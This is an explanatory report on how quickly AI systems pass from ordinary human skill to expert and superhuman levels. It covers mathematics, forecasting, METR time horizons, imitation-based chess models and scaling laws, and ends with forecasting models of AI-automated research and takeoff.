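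One of the papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The conjecture is that certain points in a strip all lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had only excluded them from a thin sliver at the strip's edges, and the October paper excluded them from a quarter of it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the whole conjecture, working with the company's internal Claude models.

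The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This is evidence against the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can take more searching than insight.

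This pace may not last. Human mathematicians had failed to solve the problems on the list, but some were probably well suited to AI, which could solve those quickly and then slow down. People also worked with AI on some of the results, including the Riemann hypothesis. Even so, no mathematician has ever solved hundreds of open problems across most branches of mathematics, so AI is now superhuman at finding proofs. It reached that level about two and a half years after struggling with high-school mathematics, and about five years after struggling with children's word problems. Chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to better than the best human.

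The October model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 9%. This low success rate hardly matters in mathematics, because a failed attempt wastes some computing time and a successful one can be checked. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result costs $100 to $1,000. But a surgeon or pilot with the same success rate would be useless. The counts also measure only one part of a mathematician's work, because other people had already decided these problems were worth solving.

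### Forecasting

Superforecasters are people with a long record of unusually accurate predictions about politics, economics and other world events. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its test ForecastBench in 2024, the best language models were about as accurate as members of the public and clearly worse than superforecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about two years later, the institute announced that AI had probably caught up with skilled forecasters on this test.

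De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. By August 2026 AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a public tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the tournament's scores are public.

Metaculus also runs a regular match between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question, where zero would be a tie:

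| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots fell further behind during the first half of 2025, then nearly closed the gap within a year. A trend line through the first four seasons would have suggested that AI was getting worse at forecasting.

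The difference in the latest season is far too small to be statistically significant, but scores vary so much from question to question that a modest real difference could go unnoticed. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. The bots have caught up with professional forecasters as a group, but not yet with the best of them.

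The results also depend heavily on which bots are included. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in summer 2026, about as badly as the ten best had done two years earlier. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), an AI superforecaster is usually an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Without that program, the model may forecast much worse.

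Alexander also met a founder who said their AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and he believed the story. Stories like this are weak evidence even when true. If thousands of people let a program place risky bets, a few will make a fortune by luck, and those are the ones who talk about it. The Metaculus matches are much better evidence because the losers' scores are published too.

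### Easy questions and repeated tries

Models still make mistakes on questions that almost any adult can answer, although this weakness is shrinking. On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, nine ordinary people averaged 83.7%. Its creators used to say that people beat every model they had tested, including Claude Fable with 81.9%, but they have since crossed out that statement.

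*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models get easy questions right every time. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants of the same question, their average fell to 86%. Across all 18 models, the share of questions a model got right at least once was 8 to 80 percentage points higher than the share it got right reliably. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and longer reasoning helped much less with those mistakes than with text.

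These numbers make models look somewhat worse than they are in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in testing, which excluded the questions that every model finds easy. Some of the fall also comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. Someone who is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Tired people also occasionally make mistakes on tasks as simple as counting coffee mugs.

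Models are also inconsistent on practical work. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models 226 questions, three times each, about how land has changed over four decades of satellite images. Each of the six leading models was right on some tries and wrong on others for between 11 and 28 questions (5% to 12%). The smaller model GPT-6 Luna was inconsistent on 100 questions (44%). The leading models were again least consistent on questions that required mapping.

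Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer helps with inconsistent mistakes, but not with questions the model always gets wrong. In the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 gave mixed answers to 13 questions and got 20 wrong all three times.

### Long tasks

Another way to compare models with people is by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI can do on its own, paid professionals to complete software tasks and timed their work. It then estimated the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself usually finishes several times faster.

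The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in 2025. METR (2026) calculates that it doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.6-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* finds that growth has since sped up to a doubling every 110 days, or about tenfold a year.

METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that any time horizon estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.

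On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so its 50% success rate is an average across tasks rather than its chance on each one. The horizon is also much shorter at higher reliability. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 and a half hours for 50% reliability and about one hour for 80%, though it soon corrected an error in its method.

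The people METR timed were experts in the sense used here, with about five years of experience on average, but they were new to the code they worked on. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and expects someone who already knew the project to be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and a program that marks the result. The models did substantially worse when METR's researchers judged the overall quality of the work instead of checking whether it passed automatic tests.

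A long task is also not necessarily difficult. Moving an old program to a new system may take a competent programmer a week, and a brilliant one might not do it much better. A growing time horizon shows that models can work for longer without going wrong, but not whether they have passed the median programmer or the best one alive.

### Large budgets

In mid-2026, METR tried comparing models with some of the best people in a narrow field. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. Ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the improvement.

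METR asked two of the leading contributors how long their improvements had taken, and estimated that making the training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then let six AI models work on the same program, with budgets of up to $10,000 each. A model's expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person spending the same amount would overtake the model in how much they improve the program.

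Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress; their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have made the training about 4% faster, compared with about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5.

The models mostly adjusted settings. They found the easy improvements quickly and then produced no new ideas, so a second $10,000 would have bought less than the first. The contest organiser would have accepted about 60% of Opus's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks that worked only for this exact target. But the organiser called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading the data the "coolest one" of the batch.

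The dollar figures are very rough. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work, Opus's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Most of the models' spending also went on experiments, while the human figure counts only labour. Both companies have since released stronger models. The experiment still shows fairly clearly that, in mid-2026, leading models could beat top specialists at a small improvement but were well behind them at a large one.

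### Why a single crossing date is misleading

AI models resolved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, eleven months before the date in the Policy Lab's first forecast for AI matching top human performers. The same models were making mistakes about coffee mugs. The table shows how far apart the dates are.

| Task | Passed or matched ordinary adults | Passed or matched experts | Passed the best people |
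|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exam questions | December 2022 | 2023 to May 2025, depending on the analysis | Probably already; October 2027 in the earlier forecast |
| Finding proofs | Before mid-2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Forecasting world events | About 2024 | Mid-2026 | Not yet |
| Abstract visual puzzles | Probably by mid-2026 | Spring 2027 (forecast) | Mid-2028 (forecast) |

Suppose a model scores one point above the experts at science and one point below them at visual puzzles. Its average is at expert level, but no expert has that profile. It would do better than a specialist in a written exam and worse in a job that mostly involves reading messy charts. Its average also depends on how many tests of each kind the analysts include, which is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection.

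Which date matters depends on how people use the model. It can't do a whole job alone until the last of the skills the job requires is good enough. A mathematician who is happy to choose the problems and check the pictures can use an assistant that is superhuman at proofs years earlier.

The date also depends on how reliable the model has to be. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 14 times as long at 50% reliability as at 80%, a gap of nearly four doublings. METR finds that the horizons at the two levels grow at similar rates. At the 2019 to 2025 pace, a company that needs 80% reliability on a task therefore has to wait about two years longer than one that needs only 50%. At the faster recent pace, it has to wait a little over one year longer.

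## What could slow AI down or speed it up at the human level?

Chess programs improved almost as fast after passing the best human as before, and AlphaGo Zero went through the human levels of Go without a pause. Neither had to copy human moves, so the champion's strength had no special significance for them. Language models are different because developers first train them to predict text that people wrote. The human level could be special for them because that text contains no examples of superhuman performance.

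### When the examples run out

The internet has billions of pages by ordinary writers but far fewer by the best lawyers or mathematicians, so a developer can download examples of ordinary competence but often has to pay experts for examples of expert work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data in the billions of dollars.

Some people in the debate over Yudkowsky's chart think AI rose quickly to roughly human level and then took years to go further because a single training run takes a model from random output to ordinary competence within months, while each later improvement takes new research. Larger training runs also need more text, by a common rule of thumb about three times as much for ten times the computation. Imitation alone can raise the model's level only if the new text is better than the old.

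Grading also gets harder. Companies improve models by asking people which of two answers is better and training the model towards the preferred one. Suppose a grader picks the better of two weak legal arguments 90% of the time, but only 60% when both are better than anything the grader could write. Getting back to 90% would take a majority vote of about 40 such graders, and only if their mistakes were independent. If they all prefer longer arguments, for example, the model learns to write long arguments.

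However, people can often recognise work that is better than they could produce. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won a game, and a mathematician may need only a week to check a proof that took a century to find. Grading AI's work is hardest where judging it takes as much skill as doing it.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders hold a related view, that language models learn poorly but make up for it with vast knowledge. A person improves far more from 1,000 games of Go than a program does. If adding knowledge raises performance only slowly, a model that depends on it will cross the human range slowly. The Policy Lab's results partly fit this view, since models overtook the experts on science exams while still near the average human on abstract visual puzzles.

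Critics reply that developers have had little reason to make game programs learn from few games, because self-play games cost almost nothing. Game networks are also roughly 100 times smaller than language models, which are perhaps 10 to 100 times smaller than human brains, and larger networks usually learn more from each example. Other critics doubt that learning ability and knowledge are separate. Much of what looks like intelligence in a scientist may be knowledge of how to solve a certain kind of problem, which would explain why some brilliant scientists reason badly outside their own field.

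### How a copy can beat the originals

A model that imitates people can perform better than they do. Suppose 100 weak chess players face the same position. Forty find the good move, and the other 60 are split evenly among six different blunders. A model that copies the group perfectly will play the good move 40% of the time. But if it always plays the most likely move, it will play the good move every time.

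Developers control this with a setting called temperature. In the usual scheme, the model raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the good move's probability stays at 40%. At 0.5, it rises to 73%, because 0.4² is 0.16 and the six blunders' squared probabilities total 0.06. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from.

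Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence*, using games from the chess website Lichess. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next characters in written records of games. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. One version learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each version then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three of its weaker settings.

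At a temperature of 0.001, the versions trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached roughly 1500. A 450-point lead over the best player in the training data corresponds to an expected score of about 93%. The advantage disappeared at a temperature of 1, as the theory predicts, because a perfect copy of a group's choices performs only at the group's average.

Much of the gain came from a small share of positions, presumably ones where a weak player is likely to blunder. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature, the 1000 version's agreement with Stockfish's top move rose only from 23% to 30%.

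The version trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player isn't like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The stronger players' moves were also less varied, so a vote had fewer independent errors to cancel. If 50 of 100 players fall for the same trap and 40 find the right move, the vote picks the wrong move, and a 40% success rate drops to zero.

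Averaging took the model to the level of a decent amateur, far below a master. Zhang and colleagues say this gives no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't.

In a later test, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, 2025) used facts about invented people and places, so the model couldn't already know the answers. When 100 simulated writers each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a model trained on their writing got over 80% right.

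They also found two ways a model can do better than a vote. If each writer knows only 1% or 10% of the facts but writes mostly about those, a model with enough writers to learn from can get nearly everything right. This works even when most people share a misconception, because those who know better write more about the subject. A model can also combine facts from different writers. If one writer knows which country a person was born in and another knows that country's capital, the model may be able to name the capital of the person's birth country, though neither writer could. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing tricks, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

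These results explain how a model can beat every specialist on a broad exam. Going far beyond the best human at a single task may require discovering new skills, which Abreu and colleagues note their framework doesn't cover.

Results from other chess transformers suggest that the training examples, not the type of network, kept the model near 1500. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes earlier transformers that learned from positions annotated by Stockfish and reached grandmaster level without looking ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a Leela network that reached a similar level by learning from self-play. The comparison isn't exact, because the Leela network takes the board position as input, while the model in *Transcendence* was given only written moves.

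### Work that a program can mark

Self-play is one form of reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts but no human examples. A computer can score code by running it to see whether it works, or a formal proof by checking it line by line, and these checks work just as well when the answer is better than any person's.

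This is probably the main reason language models haven't stalled at the human level in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks an index that combines many tests. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. So progress sped up while models were passing from average human to expert on the Policy Lab's scale, when a hard limit on imitation would have slowed it.

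Part of the speed-up may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress on long software tasks will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computation. If a developer raises that share from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets 50 times as much computation, even if the total stays fixed. After that, its computation can at most double unless the total grows.

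Progress on open-ended work is slower. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's tests to longer tasks and to some that require judgement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

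Data from inside AI companies also suggest that AI's performance in real work lags behind its test scores. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that models complete in real research at OpenAI and Google with the length their test scores imply. At 80% reliability, the test scores imply tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both task lengths grew tenfold a year, real work would be about a year and a half behind the tests. But Naam finds that from June to October 2026, the task length measured inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolated length, so the delay may be getting longer.

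The companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of checkability. For example, a model may fail at a company's research because nobody wrote down what a colleague would know. Still, in the same autumn that models resolved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, METR's staff couldn't use any of the tests that models designed.

Slow feedback can hold AI back as much as unclear feedback. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million practice games had taken a day to produce a result, playing them one at a time would have taken over 13,000 years, and playing 1,000 at a time would have taken over 13 years. Feedback on the choice of a research direction is worse, because the result may take years and people may still disagree about whether the choice was good.

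Developers can make some open-ended work easier to check, for example by asking a model to predict the results of past experiments that it hasn't read about. Skills learned on checkable work may also carry over to work that is harder to check. A model that learns to find errors in proofs, for example, may get better at finding them in legal arguments. How much carries over is one of the largest uncertainties about how quickly AI will cross the range of human skill outside mathematics and programming.

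### What another 200 points costs

Even when a machine has a reliable way to learn, each improvement usually costs more than the last. In many AI systems, performance rises roughly with the logarithm of computation:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computation)

Here a is a starting level and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. If the first gain of b costs $1 million, two gains cost $10 million in total and three cost $100 million. Progress looks steady only because developers keep multiplying what they spend and improving their algorithms.

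*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength grows with training computation in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games.

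Jones points out that a very simple game gives the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps more computation in Hex just gives a program more strategies to choose from, but Jones admits the match could be a coincidence.

Suppose a machine has to gain 2,000 Elo points, the distance from a beginner to the champion in chess, and gains 500 points per OOM as in Hex. It needs four OOMs, or 10,000 times as much effective compute. The crossing time is then:

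years = (2,000 / 500) / (OOMs of effective compute per year)

Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Better algorithms and data add to this, but estimates of how much vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of about three- or fourfold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four- to fivefold. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

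| What grows | OOMs per year | Years to gain 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Computation doubles every two years | 0.15 | 27 |
| Software only, threefold a year | 0.48 | 8.4 |
| Computation only, fivefold a year | 0.70 | 5.7 |
| Computation fivefold, software threefold | 1.18 | 3.4 |
| Computation fivefold, software tenfold | 1.70 | 2.4 |

The top row is roughly the historical pace at which computer chips improved. It implies a gain of 75 points a year, close to the 58 a year that chess programs gained as they approached the best human's level. The match is partly luck, since Hex isn't chess and the programs worked differently, but it suggests why programs took decades to cross the human range in games in the past and might take only a few years at today's rates of growth.

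This formula doesn't depend on where human level is. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 500 points, gaining 200 points takes about 2.5 times as much compute, whether the machine is just below the champion or just above. Progress ends only at the task's ceiling, and in Hex the gains stopped at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven and widened the gap between random and perfect play by 500 points.

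More computation can also fail to help. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports similar scaling in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. But in draughts and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, networks got worse beyond a certain size, and in Oware this happened well short of perfect play. Many games of draughts or Oware end in the same few positions, so these positions come up very often in training. Larger networks became better at judging them and worse at judging the early positions that matter more.

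Improvements in AI software may also depend on growth in computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested language-model improvements that came after an older type of network, and found that together they made small models about eight times as efficient. It estimates a gain of about 3,360 times at the scale of leading models, because the most important improvements help more as models grow. That estimate relies on a very long extrapolation from small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of past advances and some small tests.

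If they are right, a chip shortage would also slow software progress, and the table's software-only row is too optimistic. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is a partial counterexample. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important innovations also work best at large scale. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that much of the progress comes from better training data, which might depend less on having more chips.

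### Faster, more numerous and never tired

A machine can outproduce the best human without giving better answers. Imagine an AI system that programs exactly as well as a median practitioner but works ten times as fast, for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. One copy would do 42 weeks' worth of that practitioner's work in a week. In the company records that Jørgensen cites, the most productive programmer completed about 17 times as many tasks as the average one. A single copy of the AI system would complete more tasks than that person, and its owner could run 1,000 copies.

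A large memory is a separate advantage. A system that knows the case law of 50 countries can answer a question that would otherwise take a team of lawyers, even if it reasons no better than any of them.

Volume matters much less when only the single best result counts. A thousand median chess players won't produce the world champion's moves by playing more games. Repeated attempts help more when someone can pick out the best one. If the attempts are independent and their quality follows a normal curve, the best of 1,000 averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

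A machine's speed also lets it do more thinking before each answer. Jones found that a game-playing program trained with a tenth of the computation could play equally well if it used about 15 times as much computation to choose its moves. A developer can therefore make a system stronger without training it again, but each answer then takes more computation.

Work that depends on the outside world limits all these advantages. Suppose a biology project takes 100 days, including ten spent waiting for cells to grow. A system that does the other 90 days' work 42 times as fast finishes the project in about 12 days, which is about eight times as fast. However fast the system works, the project still takes at least ten days. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effect on society more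 than its capabilities do. In AI research, however, extra output could in turn speed up the growth of effective compute.

### Which tasks should AI cross quickly?

Each mechanism favours different tasks, and often a different part of the human range.

| Mechanism | Fast crossing | Slow crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | From base skill to ordinary competence at anything people write about a lot, such as business letters | From expert to world-class, or any skill that people rarely write down, such as surgery |
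| Averaging out errors | Work where many people make independent mistakes, such as proofreading or reading X-rays | Work where most people make the same mistake |
| Learning from automatic checks | Mathematics, programming and games | Choosing research directions or running a company |
| Adding computation | Tasks where a few OOMs separate a beginner from the best human | Tasks with a wider range, or any task if spending stops growing |
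| Speed and copying | Work that people can divide up, such as translating documents or fixing software bugs | Work that waits for experiments, or where only the single best result counts |

Many jobs fall under several rows. In medicine, a model can learn to read scans using the judgments of thousands of doctors, whose mistakes partly cancel out, and later test results often show who was right. Choosing between two treatments for a rare disease is much harder to learn, because there are few patients and the outcome may take ten years to appear. AI could therefore pass the best radiologists at reading scans long before it passes the best specialists at choosing treatments.

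Novels could show an even wider split. AI should match the median novelist fairly quickly, because there is plenty of ordinary fiction to imitate, and it could outproduce every novelist alive. But it could take much longer to write a better book than the best novelists, because there are few great novels to learn from, no program can grade a new one, and good critics disagree about quality.

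## How do forecasters turn human skill gaps into forecasts of superhuman AI?

Lawyers and AI researchers have no published ratings like the Elo ratings used in games, so some forecasters measure AI's progress in such fields on a scale based on differences in skill among professionals. They estimate how many standard deviations (SDs) of human skill an AI gains from each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute.

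### What one OOM buys

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out a simple version of this method to estimate how capable AI would be a year after it took over all research at an AI company. His median guess was that better software would increase effective compute by six orders of magnitude (OOMs) in that year, and he needed to translate that increase into skill.

He started with exams that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took. He converted each score's percentile among human candidates into standard deviations, assuming a normal curve. A rise from the 50th percentile to the 84th is a gain of one standard deviation, and so is a rise from the 84th to the 98th.

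| Exam | Who takes it | GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, reading and mathematics | University applicants | 0.5 SD |
| GRE, quantitative | Graduate school applicants | 1.0 SD |
| LSAT | Law school applicants | 1.2 SD |
| GRE, verbal | Graduate school applicants | 1.4 SD |
| AP Calculus | School pupils | 1.9 SD |

The average gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is a little over one standard deviation (SD). Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than GPT-3.5, which gives about 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM.

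Later models fit this estimate. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one SD better than the model before it on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computation as o1, and Greenblatt finds it plausible that the increase from o1-preview to o1 was about as large. He settles on 1.2 SDs per OOM, with "huge error bars". He raised his estimate somewhat because of the comparison with human brain size.

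He also estimates that effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 OOMs. At that rate, AI would gain about 1.4 SDs a year. Measured against virologists, models improved by 0.9 SDs a year. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five SDs above the median, so AI would take about three and a half years to get from the median to the best at 1.4 SDs a year, or five and a half years at 0.9.

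The method mixes different groups of people, as Greenblatt acknowledges. The SAT compares university applicants of all abilities, while members of a profession are more alike in ability. If a profession admits only the top tenth of the population, a gain of 1.2 SDs among the public equals 2.9 SDs within the profession. AI would then cross the professional range faster than he estimates. But models do better on exams than in real work, which would slow the crossing.

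### Six SDs above the best human

Greenblatt's example starts with a system 0.5 standard deviations (SDs) below the best humans in AI research and one SD below them in other research. Six orders of magnitude, at 1.2 SDs each, add 7.2 SDs. The system ends up 6.7 SDs above the best humans in AI research and 6.2 above them in other fields, which he rounds to about six.

To picture such a level, he imagines many Earths, each with its own two million people in the profession:

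| SDs above the median | Position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | About 300,000th |
| 2 | About 50,000th |
| 3 | About 2,700th |
| 4 | About 63rd |
| 5 | Best person from 2 Earths |
| 6 | Best person from 500 Earths |
| 7 | Best person from 400,000 Earths |

A system six standard deviations (SDs) above the best human is 11 SDs above the median. If skill followed a normal curve that far out, finding a person that good would take more than a billion trillion Earths. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably stops at seven to nine SDs because the human brain has physical limits, so the number of Earths is only illustrative.

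He also assumes that each OOM triples the number of copies of the system and makes each copy 1.25 times as fast. In his example, a company that starts with 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed would have about 20 million working at 200 times human speed a year later. They would do as much work as four billion people, without counting their greater skill.

### Counting ranks instead

Greenblatt also considers a model based on rank, in which each order of magnitude improves a system's position 20-fold, for example from matching the 1,000th-best engineer to matching the 50th-best. Once a system matches the best person, a tenfold improvement in rank makes it as good as the best person from ten Earths. He applies the model only to roughly the top quarter of a profession.

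The two models give quite different forecasts for a field of two million:

| | SD model | Rank model |
|---|---|---|
| OOMs needed to go from 1,000th to best | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Lead over the best AI researcher after six OOMs | 6.7 SDs | About 2.4 SDs |

They differ because top performers become rare quickly on a normal curve. Going from one SD above the median to two improves a person's rank about sevenfold, while going from four to five improves it more than a hundredfold. A model that adds the same number of SDs for every OOM therefore passes through the last few ranks quickly.

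Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall but expects it to be too fast near the top of the human range, judging by how long AI has taken to cross that range in the past. The rank model is too slow above the human range. He guesses that the best Go program anyone could now build with a large training budget would have three to eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than it needs to match the best human. He thinks this program would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, but under the rank model, three extra orders of magnitude would make it only as good as the best player from 8,000 Earths.

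He also offers a method that doesn't need OOMs. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of the median researcher at an AI company to the level of the best few, and then makes five years' worth of progress in one year. In that year it should improve by another 2.5 times that gap. If the gap is 3 SDs, the improvement is 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 in his main example.

This method uses AI's actual progress through the profession, so forecasters can't apply it until AI has nearly reached the top. They must also allow for any help AI gave to the research. If AI crossed the gap in one year while research was running at three times its normal speed, the gap represents three years of ordinary progress. Five years of ordinary progress would then add only about 1.7 gaps.

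### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI might automate its own development. One of its milestones is an Automated Coder, which can replace all of a company's programmers. Another is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the company's best researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, so the company no longer needs human researchers.

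Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, comes later. The model defines it by a gap in skill:

ASI − best human = 2 × (best human − median professional)

If the best human is five SDs above the median, ASI is 15 SDs above the median. The system in Greenblatt's example, at about 11 SDs, would outperform every human but fall well short of ASI. The definition also requires such a lead at virtually all cognitive tasks, so a system that had it only in mathematics would not count.

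The size of the gap depends on who counts as a professional, because some professions are far more selective than others. The modellers therefore imagine that everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job, and use the median person in that group.

Much of the forecast depends on research taste, which means skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results. An AI company with unlimited programmers would still have a limited number of chips for experiments. Better taste lets it learn more from each one. The model combines the two:

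research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and computing power, and more of one only partly makes up for a lack of the other. Extra coding labour also has diminishing returns, so by default four times as much labour only about doubles the speed of the work.

### When does AI research speed itself up?

Better AI has better research taste, which helps a company build still better AI. But good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

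Suppose a company gets no new chips and no further benefit from automating its coding, so that all extra progress comes from taste. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. If we ignore the ultimate limits of intelligence, each doubling of research speed takes this long relative to the one before:

2^(β/m − 1)

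In the December 2025 version, the median values are m = 0.248 and β = 0.315. With these values, each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the last. If m is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the last. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity, and it occurred in 38% of their simulations. In 17% of simulations, each doubling took at most about 70% as long as the last, which was the ratio in the model behind *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario.

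AI can still reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity, because companies keep buying chips and improving their software. The table gives the chances of a fast takeoff, starting from the Automated Coder. The last column shows the personal forecast of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers.

| Time from Automated Coder to ASI | Model | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
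| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| 3 years or more, or never | 57% | 40% |

Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in the wider economy. His median is about two years, compared with about five in the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, has a median of about a year and a half.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives new estimates of how much better the best researcher is than the median and how many SDs of taste AI gains as effective compute grows. The last column below shows the formula's results with these new estimates and the December value of β.

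| Estimate | Best researcher's taste (median = 1) | Taste slope, on the model's scale | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 4.35 | 2.69 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 4 | 3 | 0.89 |

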